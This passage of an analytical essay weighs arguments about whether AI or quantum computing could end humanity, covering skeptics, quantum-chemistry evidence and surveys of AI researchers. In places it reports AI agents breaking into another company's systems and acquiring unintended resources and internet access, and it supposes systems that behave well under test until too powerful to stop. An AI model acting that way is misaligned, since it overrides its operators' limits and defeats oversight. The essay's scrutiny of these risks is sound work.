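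Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Some people at Anthropic agree with part of this. Conitzer quotes a company post on self-improving AI, which concedes that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and that bottlenecks would still set the pace for most people.

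The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. More importantly, AI companies are the first to adopt AI. They face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and need nobody's permission to use a new model to build the next one. The group also denies that learning has a fixed speed limit. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades more because they learn inefficiently than because of the demands of real roads.

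There is good evidence that hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, which would delay many of its effects, good and bad, but offers little protection against a danger that begins inside an AI company. The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for the claim that risks arise at deployment, because the agents hadn't been released and still broke into another company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. That seems fair, but it means society has to exercise control earlier, inside the laboratory, where the public has much less influence.

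In a later note, Narayanan still expects no sudden jump even if AI automates every well-defined task, because people will have to do the work between the tasks. He considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. But he thinks "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which AI improves AI in a closed loop without people, could undermine this safeguard. He suggests regulating it, which brings him close to the people he usually argues against.

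### The difficulty of killing everyone

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) objects to the last step of the argument, from lost control to extinction. He says that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how this would wipe out the whole species, and that he has never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. He finds that part of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* weak, and thinks such writers know little about how wars work.

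The debate of September 2026 gave him some support. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had set it off, admitted that specific scenarios were "very difficult to convey", according to Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026). In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, dismissed the scenarios as "sci-fi" that helps the companies recruit. Researchers at RAND judged that safeguards in the command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, though this could change if militaries gave AI a part in the decisions. In their scenario for an engineered disease, people carry out the attack.

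Security specialists also criticized a more specific warning by Dario Amodei, who had written that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to the objections Sabin collected, a single takeover is hard to imagine because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because it uses its victims' devices, while AI agents need large models and a lot of computing power. Companies can monitor and cut off agents that run on commercial models, and attackers who use open models have to pay for the computing.

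Other specialists told her that a swarm could do billions in damage without controlling everything, for instance by compromising a few widely used software providers. Limits on computing power would also constrain agents less if they could steal it. But both groups were discussing an economic disaster, and even if Amodei's forecast came true in full, the result would fall far short of extinction.

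One reply to the lack of a convincing extinction scenario is that people can't be expected to describe the plan of something much smarter than they are. Someone who plays a chess engine can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. Conitzer separates three outcomes that people imagine for self-improving AI. It might be a much stronger version of today's systems that stays mostly in the digital world. It might run factories and robots but still reason in terms that people understand. Or it might think in ways so foreign that asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. If the third is possible, we should expect to lack a convincing scenario. But the same could be said of any imagined danger, so this reply can only explain why the evidence is missing, whereas chess players have seen the engine win.

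A better reply is that an existential catastrophe doesn't require everyone to die. Marcus's military objections don't apply to gradual disempowerment, which involves nothing like a war. The danger may not require a rogue AI either. The researcher Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, attributes it to the power that superintelligence would confer and to how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue AI implausible. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is also more worried about people with AI than about AI itself, but he describes people using it to "oppress, hurt and kill" others, which wouldn't necessarily threaten the whole species.

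Marcus's objection therefore does real damage to confident claims that everyone will die, and much less to the broader claim about existential risk.

### Extinction talk as a distraction or a sales pitch

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how talk of extinction could be good for business. Ordinary hype is the promise of a product soon, and it usually ends in disappointment. What he calls "deep hype" is the promise to transform civilization at some undefined time, which nobody can check, so investors can go on believing it. Existential risk adds a moral motive, because investors who take enormous gambles can present themselves as guardians of humanity's future and treat democratic regulation as an obstacle.

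Several critics made similar complaints in 2026. Marcus thinks a decade of warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors take each new alarm as a sign that the technology must be worth billions. Jordan expects the companies to use saving humanity as an excuse when they miss their financial targets. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centers and the use of AI in war while executives get rich.

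Skeptics disagree about whether extinction warnings work as marketing. LeCun told Forlini that telling people AI could kill them all is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Conitzer also wonders whether any company would advertise how much damage its product can do. Motives are a poor guide to who is right, though. LeCun also runs an AI company, which public fear could hurt, but that doesn't make him wrong.

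Unlike the other three objections, this one questions the credibility of the people making the argument, not any of its five premises. Their credibility matters when the evidence is their word, as with a signature or an insider's estimate, and a reader who suspects a commercial motive should give such evidence less weight. It doesn't matter when outsiders can check the argument for themselves. Some of the newer warnings are also easier to check than deep hype is supposed to be, because they have dates. Amodei's forecast about the internet extends to September 2027, but he said only that it could happen, so the forecast would be weakened, not refuted, if it hasn't happened by then.

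Whether extinction warnings distract people from other dangers is a factual question. Concern about one danger can crowd out another, but it can also make people more willing to regulate AI in general. In one survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry, so it has hardly displaced other concerns within the field. If the warnings were a distraction, that would be a reason to discuss the risk differently, but it would not make the risk any smaller.

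### Caution among academic researchers

Conitzer recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar where the participants fell into three groups: people from industry, academics and futurists. A futurist greeted him by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. The academics disliked such speculation because their field had lived through "AI winters", periods when it had a bad reputation for promising far more than it could deliver. They had learned to emphasize rigorous results over predictions.

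He now finds the groups harder to tell apart. Academics are still somewhat more cautious about the future, but AI can already do so much that they need less speculation to take the subject seriously. Researchers also used to find that methods worked less well than they had hoped, but recently some methods have worked much better. Some of his colleagues say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but carry on with their lives as before.

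This is one researcher's impression, and it would take a survey to show how many others share it. Jordan told Cerf almost the opposite, that young people at the companies have this fear and researchers don't. Conitzer doesn't claim to know that disaster is coming. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing security holes to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants were imagining completely different futures, and that nobody yet has a clear way to think about which is likely.

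He also worked out how the size of the risk affects the race between companies. Suppose two players each decide whether to start the process. Each player who starts gains 1 and does expected damage of *r* to both players. Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*.

| Expected damage *r* | Best choice for each player | Result |
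|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Start | Both gain |
| Between ½ and 1 | Start | Both lose, and would prefer that neither had started |
| Above 1 | Hold back | Nobody starts |

Only the middle row is a prisoner's dilemma. A skeptic who thinks *r* is small can agree that companies are racing and see nothing wrong with it. Someone who thinks *r* is large has more trouble explaining why anyone races at all. Conitzer suggests that the damage may not accumulate, since a second disaster can't end humanity again, so a player who expects the other to start anyway might start too and at least get the benefit. A simpler explanation is that the companies believe *r* is lower than their critics do.

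### The points in dispute

**How capable AI becomes, and how fast.** The philosopher Dan Williams observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that predictions about superintelligence combine a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Many skeptics now accept much of the claim about direction, so the dispute is increasingly about speed. Narayanan points to software teams that let AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster. He expects the same in AI research, with activity increasing much more than progress. The other side expects the gains to compound once AI does the whole job. A few years of largely automated research should show who is right, but that won't reassure anyone who thinks those years are the dangerous ones.

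Narayanan and Kapoor trust people to withhold power from AI systems that haven't earned it. Their opponents expect people to hand over that power, either on their own or because a capable system persuades them. Geoffrey Irving thinks persuasion is one of four skills a takeover would need, but *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI won't be much better at persuasion than people who use AI themselves. Conitzer doubts that human oversight would work. If judges already defer to a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk, he asks, how likely are people to overrule a superhuman AI that assures them the next version is safe?

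In a 2019 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, the researcher Rohin Shah said he expected that AI would fail in smaller ways before it failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that people would learn from the smaller failures. The 2026 incidents, which were alarming but killed nobody, fit the first part of that prediction well. The second part is less certain, because developers might patch a particular fault without understanding its cause, and a system that recognized tests could behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

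**Whether speculative probabilities deserve weight.** A 10% chance of an AI takeover may express uncertainty about whether the argument for it is right at all, unlike a 10% chance of rolling a particular number on a ten-sided die, which describes how the die behaves. *AI as Normal Technology* calls a risk speculative when the true risk might be zero, and considers catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk it discusses. It recommends working to reduce the uncertainty and avoiding drastic measures that could do harm if the danger isn't real. Opponents reply that people have to act on the uncertainty that remains, whatever its source, and that waiting for better evidence is also risky. The available estimates don't settle the dispute, partly because superforecasters give much lower probabilities than many AI researchers do, and partly because critics such as the computer scientist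 Thomas Dietterich object to how surveys word the questions.

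## The dispute over whether quantum computing could endanger humanity

Far fewer people have argued that quantum computing threatens humanity than that AI does. The most detailed argument is probably in a short 2022 paper about simulating molecules. Other writers have warned that broken encryption could start a war, that quantum computing is more dangerous than AI, or that it could make AI more powerful. None of them estimates the probability that quantum computing will end humanity.

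### Schiffer's argument

*Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk* (Schiffer, 2022) focuses mainly on chemistry. How a molecule behaves depends on its electrons, which obey quantum mechanics. To describe them exactly, an ordinary computer has to store a list of numbers that can double in length with each additional place an electron could occupy. A molecule with 152 such places could require 2¹⁵² numbers, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, far more than any ordinary computer could store. A quantum computer could represent each place with a single qubit.

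Schiffer's argument has four premises:

1. People will eventually build a large, reliable quantum computer.
2. It will simulate molecules and materials exponentially faster than ordinary computers can.
3. These simulations will greatly speed up research and development.
4. Faster research will create new dangers before people learn to control them.

He concludes that quantum computers could increase existential risk, but accepts that they could also reduce it. He doesn't think code-breaking matters much for human survival, because people can switch to encryption that quantum computers are not known to break.

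The first premise is plausible. Schiffer defines a large quantum computer as one with more than 1,000 reliable qubits, known as logical qubits. No known law of physics forbids such a machine, but it is a long way off. According to Eisert and Preskill's *Mind the gaps* (2025), today's best machines can run fewer than 10,000 two-qubit operations per calculation, while a broadly useful one might need to run a trillion. They say nobody knows when a broadly useful machine will arrive. Schiffer's argument doesn't depend on the date, though a later arrival would give people more time to prepare.

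### How much faster the simulations would be

"Exponentially faster" is a strong claim. Suppose an ordinary computer needs 2ⁿ steps for a molecule of size *n*, and a quantum computer needs *n*³. At size 20, the ordinary computer needs about a million steps and the quantum computer needs 8,000. At size 100, the ordinary computer needs about 10³⁰ steps and the quantum computer needs a million, so the quantum computer can solve a problem that was previously impractical. Schiffer calls a technology with this kind of advantage an "enabler", and his argument is about enablers, not gradual improvements.

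*Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) appeared three months after his paper and examined the most common task in the field, finding the lowest energy a molecule's electrons can have. It concluded that evidence for an exponential advantage across chemistry "has yet to be found". John Preskill and researchers at Google and Amazon co-wrote it, so the conclusion did not come from people hostile to quantum computing.

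Their main reason is that the quantum method needs a good starting guess. The more closely the guess resembles the true state, the more likely each run is to give the right energy. For the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of metal atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, the best simple guess gave a probability of about one in ten million. An ordinary computer can find better guesses, but a method that can do that may also be able to find the energy by itself. A quantum computer can have an exponential advantage only for molecules where a good guess is easy to find but the energy is still hard for an ordinary computer to calculate.

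The FeMo-cofactor is also Schiffer's example of a molecule that would take hundreds of logical qubits to analyze. In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues used ordinary computers to estimate the lowest energy of the standard model of this molecule, to about the accuracy chemists usually want (*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*). They realized that the molecule has a huge number of competing states, but most are fairly simple. They therefore began with 78,750 possible arrangements of its electrons, discarded the unpromising ones, and studied the rest with increasingly accurate methods.

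They estimate by extrapolation that a stricter calculation would take one of the world's fastest supercomputers about 23 hours under ideal conditions, compared with 8.6 hours in a recent estimate for a future quantum computer. The quantum computer would still be faster, but by a factor of less than three.

*The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of running seven demanding molecular models on quantum and ordinary computers. The researchers assumed that a quantum computer with millions of qubits would cost $7,000 an hour, the current price of renting one with 36. Even at that optimistic price, ordinary computers were cheaper for six of the seven models. For one cluster of iron and sulfur atoms, their figures work out to about $175,000 on the quantum computer and $4,200 on ordinary processors. For the seventh model, the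 FeMo-cofactor, the result depended on how they extrapolated the ordinary computer's workload.

A government that wanted a weapon would pay $175,000, so cost alone is not much protection. But ordinary computers can already do these calculations or might plausibly manage them, so a quantum computer is just another way to do them.

This does not refute Schiffer's premise. *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry* (Genin, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary computers could still handle the metal-containing molecules it tested up to about 200 logical qubits, but Schiffer has much larger machines in mind. Eisert and Preskill also see better prospects in simulating how a quantum system changes over time than in finding its lowest energy. An exponential advantage may therefore well exist for some problems, but whether it would extend to chemical reactions and new materials in general is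 much less certain than Schiffer suggests.

### From a simulation to a weapon

Even a perfect simulation may not speed up research very much. Castaldo and Reiher write in *Utility-scale quantum computational chemistry* (2026) that one very accurate calculation hardly ever makes the key difference to a chemical problem. Chemists usually combine many calculations and experiments, and can often draw sound conclusions from imprecise ones. Reiher is well placed to judge, since he was also the lead author of the study Schiffer cites for his nitrogen example. He and Castaldo do think quantum computers could be valuable if they ran routine calculations on large numbers of ordinary molecules. That would speed up research, though probably more gradually than Schiffer imagines.

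Schiffer's most concrete scenario is about gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus to learn what would make it more contagious or deadlier. If a quantum computer could simulate some of the steps, more people might attempt this work. Schiffer calls the scenario hypothetical and refers readers to an analysis of why engineering a pandemic is much harder than non-experts, including himself, sometimes suggest.

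The researcher Jaime Sevilla had already asked two biosecurity specialists, Jassi Pannu and Gregory Lewis, a similar question for a 2019 report (Sevilla, in *Quantum Computing*). His impression was that no single bottleneck holds back biological design, and that better protein simulations would be a small improvement that wouldn't open up a drastically different range of designs. Lewis compared this to the human genome project, which gave scientists the complete sequence before they knew what to do with it. How far a virus spreads depends on cells, immune systems and people's behavior, and a simulation of a molecule's electrons doesn't model any of these.

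Sevilla also consulted Eric Drexler, who pioneered the idea of building machines atom by atom. Some people fear that this technology could produce tiny self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's resources. Drexler replied that the parts of machines built this way behave much like ordinary mechanical objects, so existing methods predict their behavior well enough and quantum simulation would make little practical difference.

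As with diseases designed with the help of AI, an attacker would still have to make and spread the substance, which takes materials, equipment, skilled people and physical tests. Quantum computers would not directly help with any of this.

Quantum computers would also have to compete with AI on ordinary computers. Sevilla listed protein folding as a possible use of quantum computing in 2019. A year later, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was accurately predicting the shapes of many proteins on ordinary hardware. Eisert and Preskill note that AI is already driving progress in many sciences, while quantum computing is aimed at a relatively small part of chemistry where the usual methods fail. AI has too little data to learn from there, and they expect that quantum simulations could eventually provide it. For now, then, AI is more of a reason to worry about computer-designed weapons than quantum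 computing is.

### Faster progress in general

Schiffer also makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on any particular weapon. He agrees with Toby Ord that technology already exposes humanity to an unsustainable level of risk. He argues that this risk will rise if quantum computers speed up technological development while people's ability to govern it stays the same.

This argument applies to anything that makes research faster, including better microscopes and more scientists. It could still be right, but it gives a special reason to worry about quantum computers only if they speed up dangerous research more than protective research.

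Schiffer acknowledges that simulations might help scientists develop vaccines and medicines or find catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They might also make gain-of-function research safer, because a simulated virus can't escape from a laboratory. But he argues that existential risks should weigh much more heavily than benefits, since an existential catastrophe offers no "try-again opportunity".

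That is a good reason to give up cheaper batteries to avoid a risk of extinction, but not to give up a vaccine that prevents extinction, because the vaccine also reduces existential risk. Suppose quantum simulation made a devastating engineered pandemic 10% more likely to start, but made countermeasures 10% less likely to fail. The overall risk would fall slightly, to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times its previous level. These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones. Sevilla's "wild guess" was that quantum computing would slightly improve protection against biological risks overall.

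Schiffer calls for more research on the risks and on ways to control the technology. He points out that it is hard to justify restricting a technology before its effects are clear, and hard to control it once it has spread. This is a reason to study the risks early, but not evidence that they are large.

### Broken encryption and war

Another argument is that a quantum computer could break the encryption protecting banks and governments before they have replaced it. In this scenario, banks discover or merely suspect a break-in and freeze all accounts, so payments fail and supply chains stop. Repairing the systems safely takes weeks or months, during which shortages of food and electricity lead to panic, and eventually to civil or international war.

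Each step is conceivable, but the first requires a serious failure to prepare. Organizations that depend on encryption have strong reasons to replace it in time, and methods designed to resist quantum computers already exist. They would probably get some warning, since many companies are working on quantum computers and publicize their progress. Predictions based on the number of physical qubits can make the danger look closer than it is. In an example from Eisert and Preskill, a machine with 1,000 logical qubits needs about a million physical ones.

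GZERO Media's *Why quantum computing could be a geopolitical time bomb* warns that governments may make the most advanced quantum computing research secret as the technology gets closer to working, which would make a "politically destabilizing quantum surprise" more likely. This is a better argument than one about criminals emptying bank accounts. But a government that could read its rivals' messages would have good reason to keep doing so secretly, because causing chaos would reveal its ability and prompt everyone to change their encryption.

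The most dangerous time would probably be a political crisis in which one nuclear power feared that another had broken its military communications. That fear might cause a war even if it were mistaken. The war would be an existential catastrophe only if it escalated to nuclear weapons and then killed everyone or permanently prevented recovery. This is a reason to replace vulnerable encryption quickly, which would remove most of the danger.

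### "Even more dangerous" than AI

In August 2022, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and the Stanford visiting scholar Mauritz Kop published an article in *Foreign Policy* called "Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence." They argued that the world had failed to regulate AI and was about to repeat the mistake with a more powerful technology. They worried about stolen bank records, exposed private communications and passwords, and the combination of quantum computing with AI. Wadhwa and Kop urged democratic countries to prepare immediately.

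The title of Wadhwa and Kop's article makes a much stronger claim than the article supports. They say quantum computing could "wreak havoc", but the harms they describe are mostly to privacy, security and fairness, and they don't explain how any of these would lead to extinction. Their comparison with AI is also out of date, because they based it on AI that still failed at simple everyday tasks.

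They also get some of the physics wrong. They suggest that quantum computers could break encryption almost instantly by trying all the combinations, but reading out a quantum computer gives only one result, so it can't simply test every key and report the right one. The known attack on public-key encryption instead exploits a mathematical pattern. They also imagine a quantum internet that moves data faster than light. The experiment they have in mind, quantum teleportation, can't do this because it also requires an ordinary message, which travels no faster than light. These mistakes don't undermine the case for better encryption, but they make quantum computers sound more broadly powerful than they are, and much of the article's alarm depends on that impression.

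The Next Web's *Counterpoint* (2022), published a few days later, argued that AI is far more dangerous because anyone with internet access can build and use it, while a quantum computer costs millions or even billions of dollars. The article compared AI to a knife and quantum computing to nuclear fusion, which could do enormous harm but is out of most people's reach.

Cost is a weaker barrier than this suggests because, as Schiffer points out, people can already use small quantum computers over the internet without owning one. But Sevilla expects the specialized hardware to be fairly easy to track and regulate, so a provider or government could monitor who uses it.

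The Next Web article also says that quantum computing "does pose an existential threat to humanity", but it never explains how, so it is a poor source for the claim.

### Quantum hardware for AI

Quantum computing might also endanger humanity by speeding up AI. Kop and Wadhwa returned to this combination in *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world* (2023), but conceded that general-purpose quantum computers were still several years away. In *Is China seeking "quantum surprise"?* (2018), CNAS, a Washington think tank, asked whether the two technologies together might bring a military revolution or whether the prospect merely combined the hype about each.

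The most widely applicable quantum speed-up comes from Grover's algorithm, a search method. The number of steps it needs grows only with the square root of the number of options, so searching a trillion options takes roughly a million steps. But if each step took a million times as long as on an ordinary computer, the advantage would disappear. Eisert and Preskill expect quantum computers to be much slower per step, and think this speed-up probably won't be valuable for many decades.

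Larger speed-ups for AI are possible, but nobody has shown that they would work for the tasks that matter in practice. AI systems learn from huge amounts of data, and loading it into a quantum computer could take long enough to cancel out the gain. Some promising results have also failed to hold up. The computer scientist Ewin Tang, for instance, found an algorithm for ordinary computers that nearly matched a well-known quantum one for recommendation systems. Eisert and Preskill describe the potential for useful quantum advantage in machine learning as "largely unknown".

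Sevilla expects quantum computing to affect AI much as extra computing power would. If more computing power makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, quantum computers could too. He also worries that abundant computing power might favor AI that developers find by brute search and don't understand. Both effects would worsen an existing danger, so this argument depends on the same questions as the broader argument about AI, including whether people can control very capable systems.

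Schiffer also describes a scenario in which an AI with harmful goals uses quantum computers over the internet to do research that would otherwise require human laboratory workers. But he acknowledges that such an AI could already pay or trick people into doing the work. A quantum computer would give it another, perhaps useful, tool, but people would already have lost control of a powerful AI by then.

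A more exotic possibility is that physicists discover something beyond quantum theory that allows far more powerful computers. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, considers two ways this could happen, one involving new kinds of measurement and the other involving physical laws connected with consciousness. He gives each a 1% chance of producing much more powerful computing in the medium term, and expects a revolution in AI if it does. He would rather humans made such a discovery while they can still influence how AI develops. Kent, a Cambridge physicist who works on these questions, says his estimates may seem high to many readers. They are estimates of a breakthrough in computing, not a catastrophe, and the machines would not be the quantum computers companies are building now.

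### The morality of the research

A humanities teacher asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how much closer to midnight quantum computing would move the Doomsday Clock. Aaronson replied in *The morality of quantum computing* that a quantum computer is not like a nuclear weapon, because "it's not going to directly kill anybody". He said it would give code-breakers an advantage, but only until people changed their encryption. The main benefit he hoped for was simulating physics and chemistry, which might help with new medicines, batteries and ways to capture carbon.

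Aaronson's hopes and Schiffer's fears about quantum computers therefore both depend on how powerful quantum simulation turns out to be. Powerful simulation would probably help people make both useful and harmful things, while weaker simulation would reduce both the benefit and the danger. When a reader pressed him, Aaronson conceded that nobody could be certain of any world-changing application apart from code-breaking.

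His answer is convincing about direct harm, but it doesn't settle whether quantum computing could cause harm indirectly. One commenter imagined a bored biologist using a quantum computer to design the most dangerous possible pathogen, then added that biologists can create dangerous pathogens with existing technology.

Sevilla considered quantum computing as a possible cause for philanthropists concerned about humanity's long-term future. He advised people with philanthropic goals against funding most research in the field or choosing a career in it. But he thought it was worth spending about 100 hours studying when large quantum computers might arrive and whether governments could regulate them.

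This recommendation is only modest evidence that the risk is small. Sevilla spent about 80 hours on the whole report, including roughly a day each on biosecurity and atom-by-atom manufacturing, and described his conclusions as educated guesses. He asked where extra money would help, so he gave lower priority to problems that governments and companies were already working on, such as encryption. But he did look for ways quantum computing might matter for humanity's future, consulted people who knew about the dangers, and didn't find a strong case for making it a priority.

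### Direct cause or risk amplifier

None of these arguments makes quantum computing a direct cause of catastrophe. In Schiffer's pandemic scenario people die from a disease, in the encryption scenario they die in a war, and in the AI scenarios the danger comes from a system that people can't control. All three dangers would exist even if nobody ever built a quantum computer.

Quantum computing is better described as a "risk amplifier", and even a small increase can matter if the original risk is large. If AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and quantum hardware raised that chance by a twentieth, it would become 10.5%.

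But nobody has shown that quantum computing would raise any of these risks by a twentieth, or even that its overall effect would be harmful. The argument about quantum simulation is the most interesting because new encryption would not remove the risk it describes, but chemistry results since 2022 have weakened it. For now, quantum computing is at most a possible amplifier of risk. The size of any effect is unknown, and it might reduce existential risk.

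## What AI researchers answer when surveyed

Thousands of AI researchers have estimated the probability that AI will end humanity, while none of the writers who warn about quantum computing has given such an estimate for that technology. But the survey questions on AI differ widely. Some are about the probability of a disaster, some about what worries researchers most, and some about whether they agree with a statement. A journalist can therefore cite one result to show that researchers fear extinction and another to show that they hardly think about it.

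### From 2012 to 2024

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013 to find out how opinion was distributed. Some people feared superintelligent AI within a few decades, while others ignored the idea or considered it science fiction. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075.

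The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, from the research project AI Impacts. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on the latest round, sums up the results in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts also calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, because its 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents.

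People usually quote the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. It defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

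The combined forecast gave even odds of that by 2047. A year earlier the date had been 2060, so researchers had brought it forward by 13 years. But 2047 is also well within the range that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a decade before. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents, but the shift after ChatGPT looks less unprecedented if researchers had held similar expectations in 2013.

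### Four questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in four ways. They asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how likely the same outcome was to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI. The third limited the first question to the next hundred years.

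| Outcome | People who answered | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same from any AI advance, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Only 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the general question because the survey randomly assigned people to one of three versions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that this was done to test whether the wording made a difference. Across the three groups, 2,637 people answered, or 95% of all respondents.

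The median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, twice the 5% median for the general question. This is strange, because the loss-of-control question covers only some of the ways the same outcome could happen. But the two groups' answers differed less than the medians suggest. The share of people who answered 10% or more was 47% for the general question and 51% for the loss-of-control question, a gap that could be mostly chance. Because people tend to choose round numbers, few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so a small change in that share can move the median from one to the other.

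The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction is therefore based on the highest of four results, and it leaves out that this result also covers disempowerment. It is more accurate to say "between 38% and 51%, depending on the question."

The means differ more than the medians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a mean of 16.2% for the general question, while "extremely bad" outcomes had a mean of 9%. People probably assign less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider it alone.

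### Optimists who see a risk of extinction

In Grace and colleagues' survey, more than half of the researchers who saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad, extinction-level outcomes still expected AI to turn out well on balance. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These optimists therefore made up about 33% of the whole sample, while 58% of all respondents saw a risk that high.

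The pessimists were just as unsure, since 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes, so a debate between "doomers" and "optimists" doesn't capture what most respondents think.

Researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although AI had improved over that time. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, while researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023.

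Other surveys of the field, which Grace and colleagues summarize, vary quite a lot:

- Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.
- Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics in 2022. 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.
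- The Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors in 2023 where "we will land with AI in the end". 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic, and 17% were pessimistic.

The linguists were asked a different question, so their 36% can't be compared directly with the 2023 results, though it sounds lower. "Plausible" doesn't specify a probability, so someone who thought the chance was 2% might have agreed or disagreed. The professors' optimism isn't evidence against a 5% risk, as the optimists in the larger survey show.

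### Researchers' views on the steps of the argument

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about several steps in the argument that AI could cause extinction. Readers can't tell from a single probability of extinction which parts of that argument a researcher accepts.

Respondents assessed the argument for an intelligence explosion: that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer was that this argument had an "even chance" of being broadly right. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

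Respondents also read a summary of an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may follow its instructions exactly and still produce something nobody wanted. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

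The researchers were most doubtful that AI would seek power. The 2023 survey listed eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median estimate was below an even chance. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents acquired resources and internet access that nobody had meant them to have. Whether that counts as seeking power is debatable, but it is much closer than most respondents would probably have expected so soon.

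The researchers also misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but by autumn 2026 AI systems were producing hundreds of mathematical results. This error doesn't mean they underestimated the risk of extinction, because a person can misjudge when a technology will arrive and still be right about its effects. But their answers reflect what they thought in 2023, and much of what they were predicting has now happened.

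### What worries researchers most

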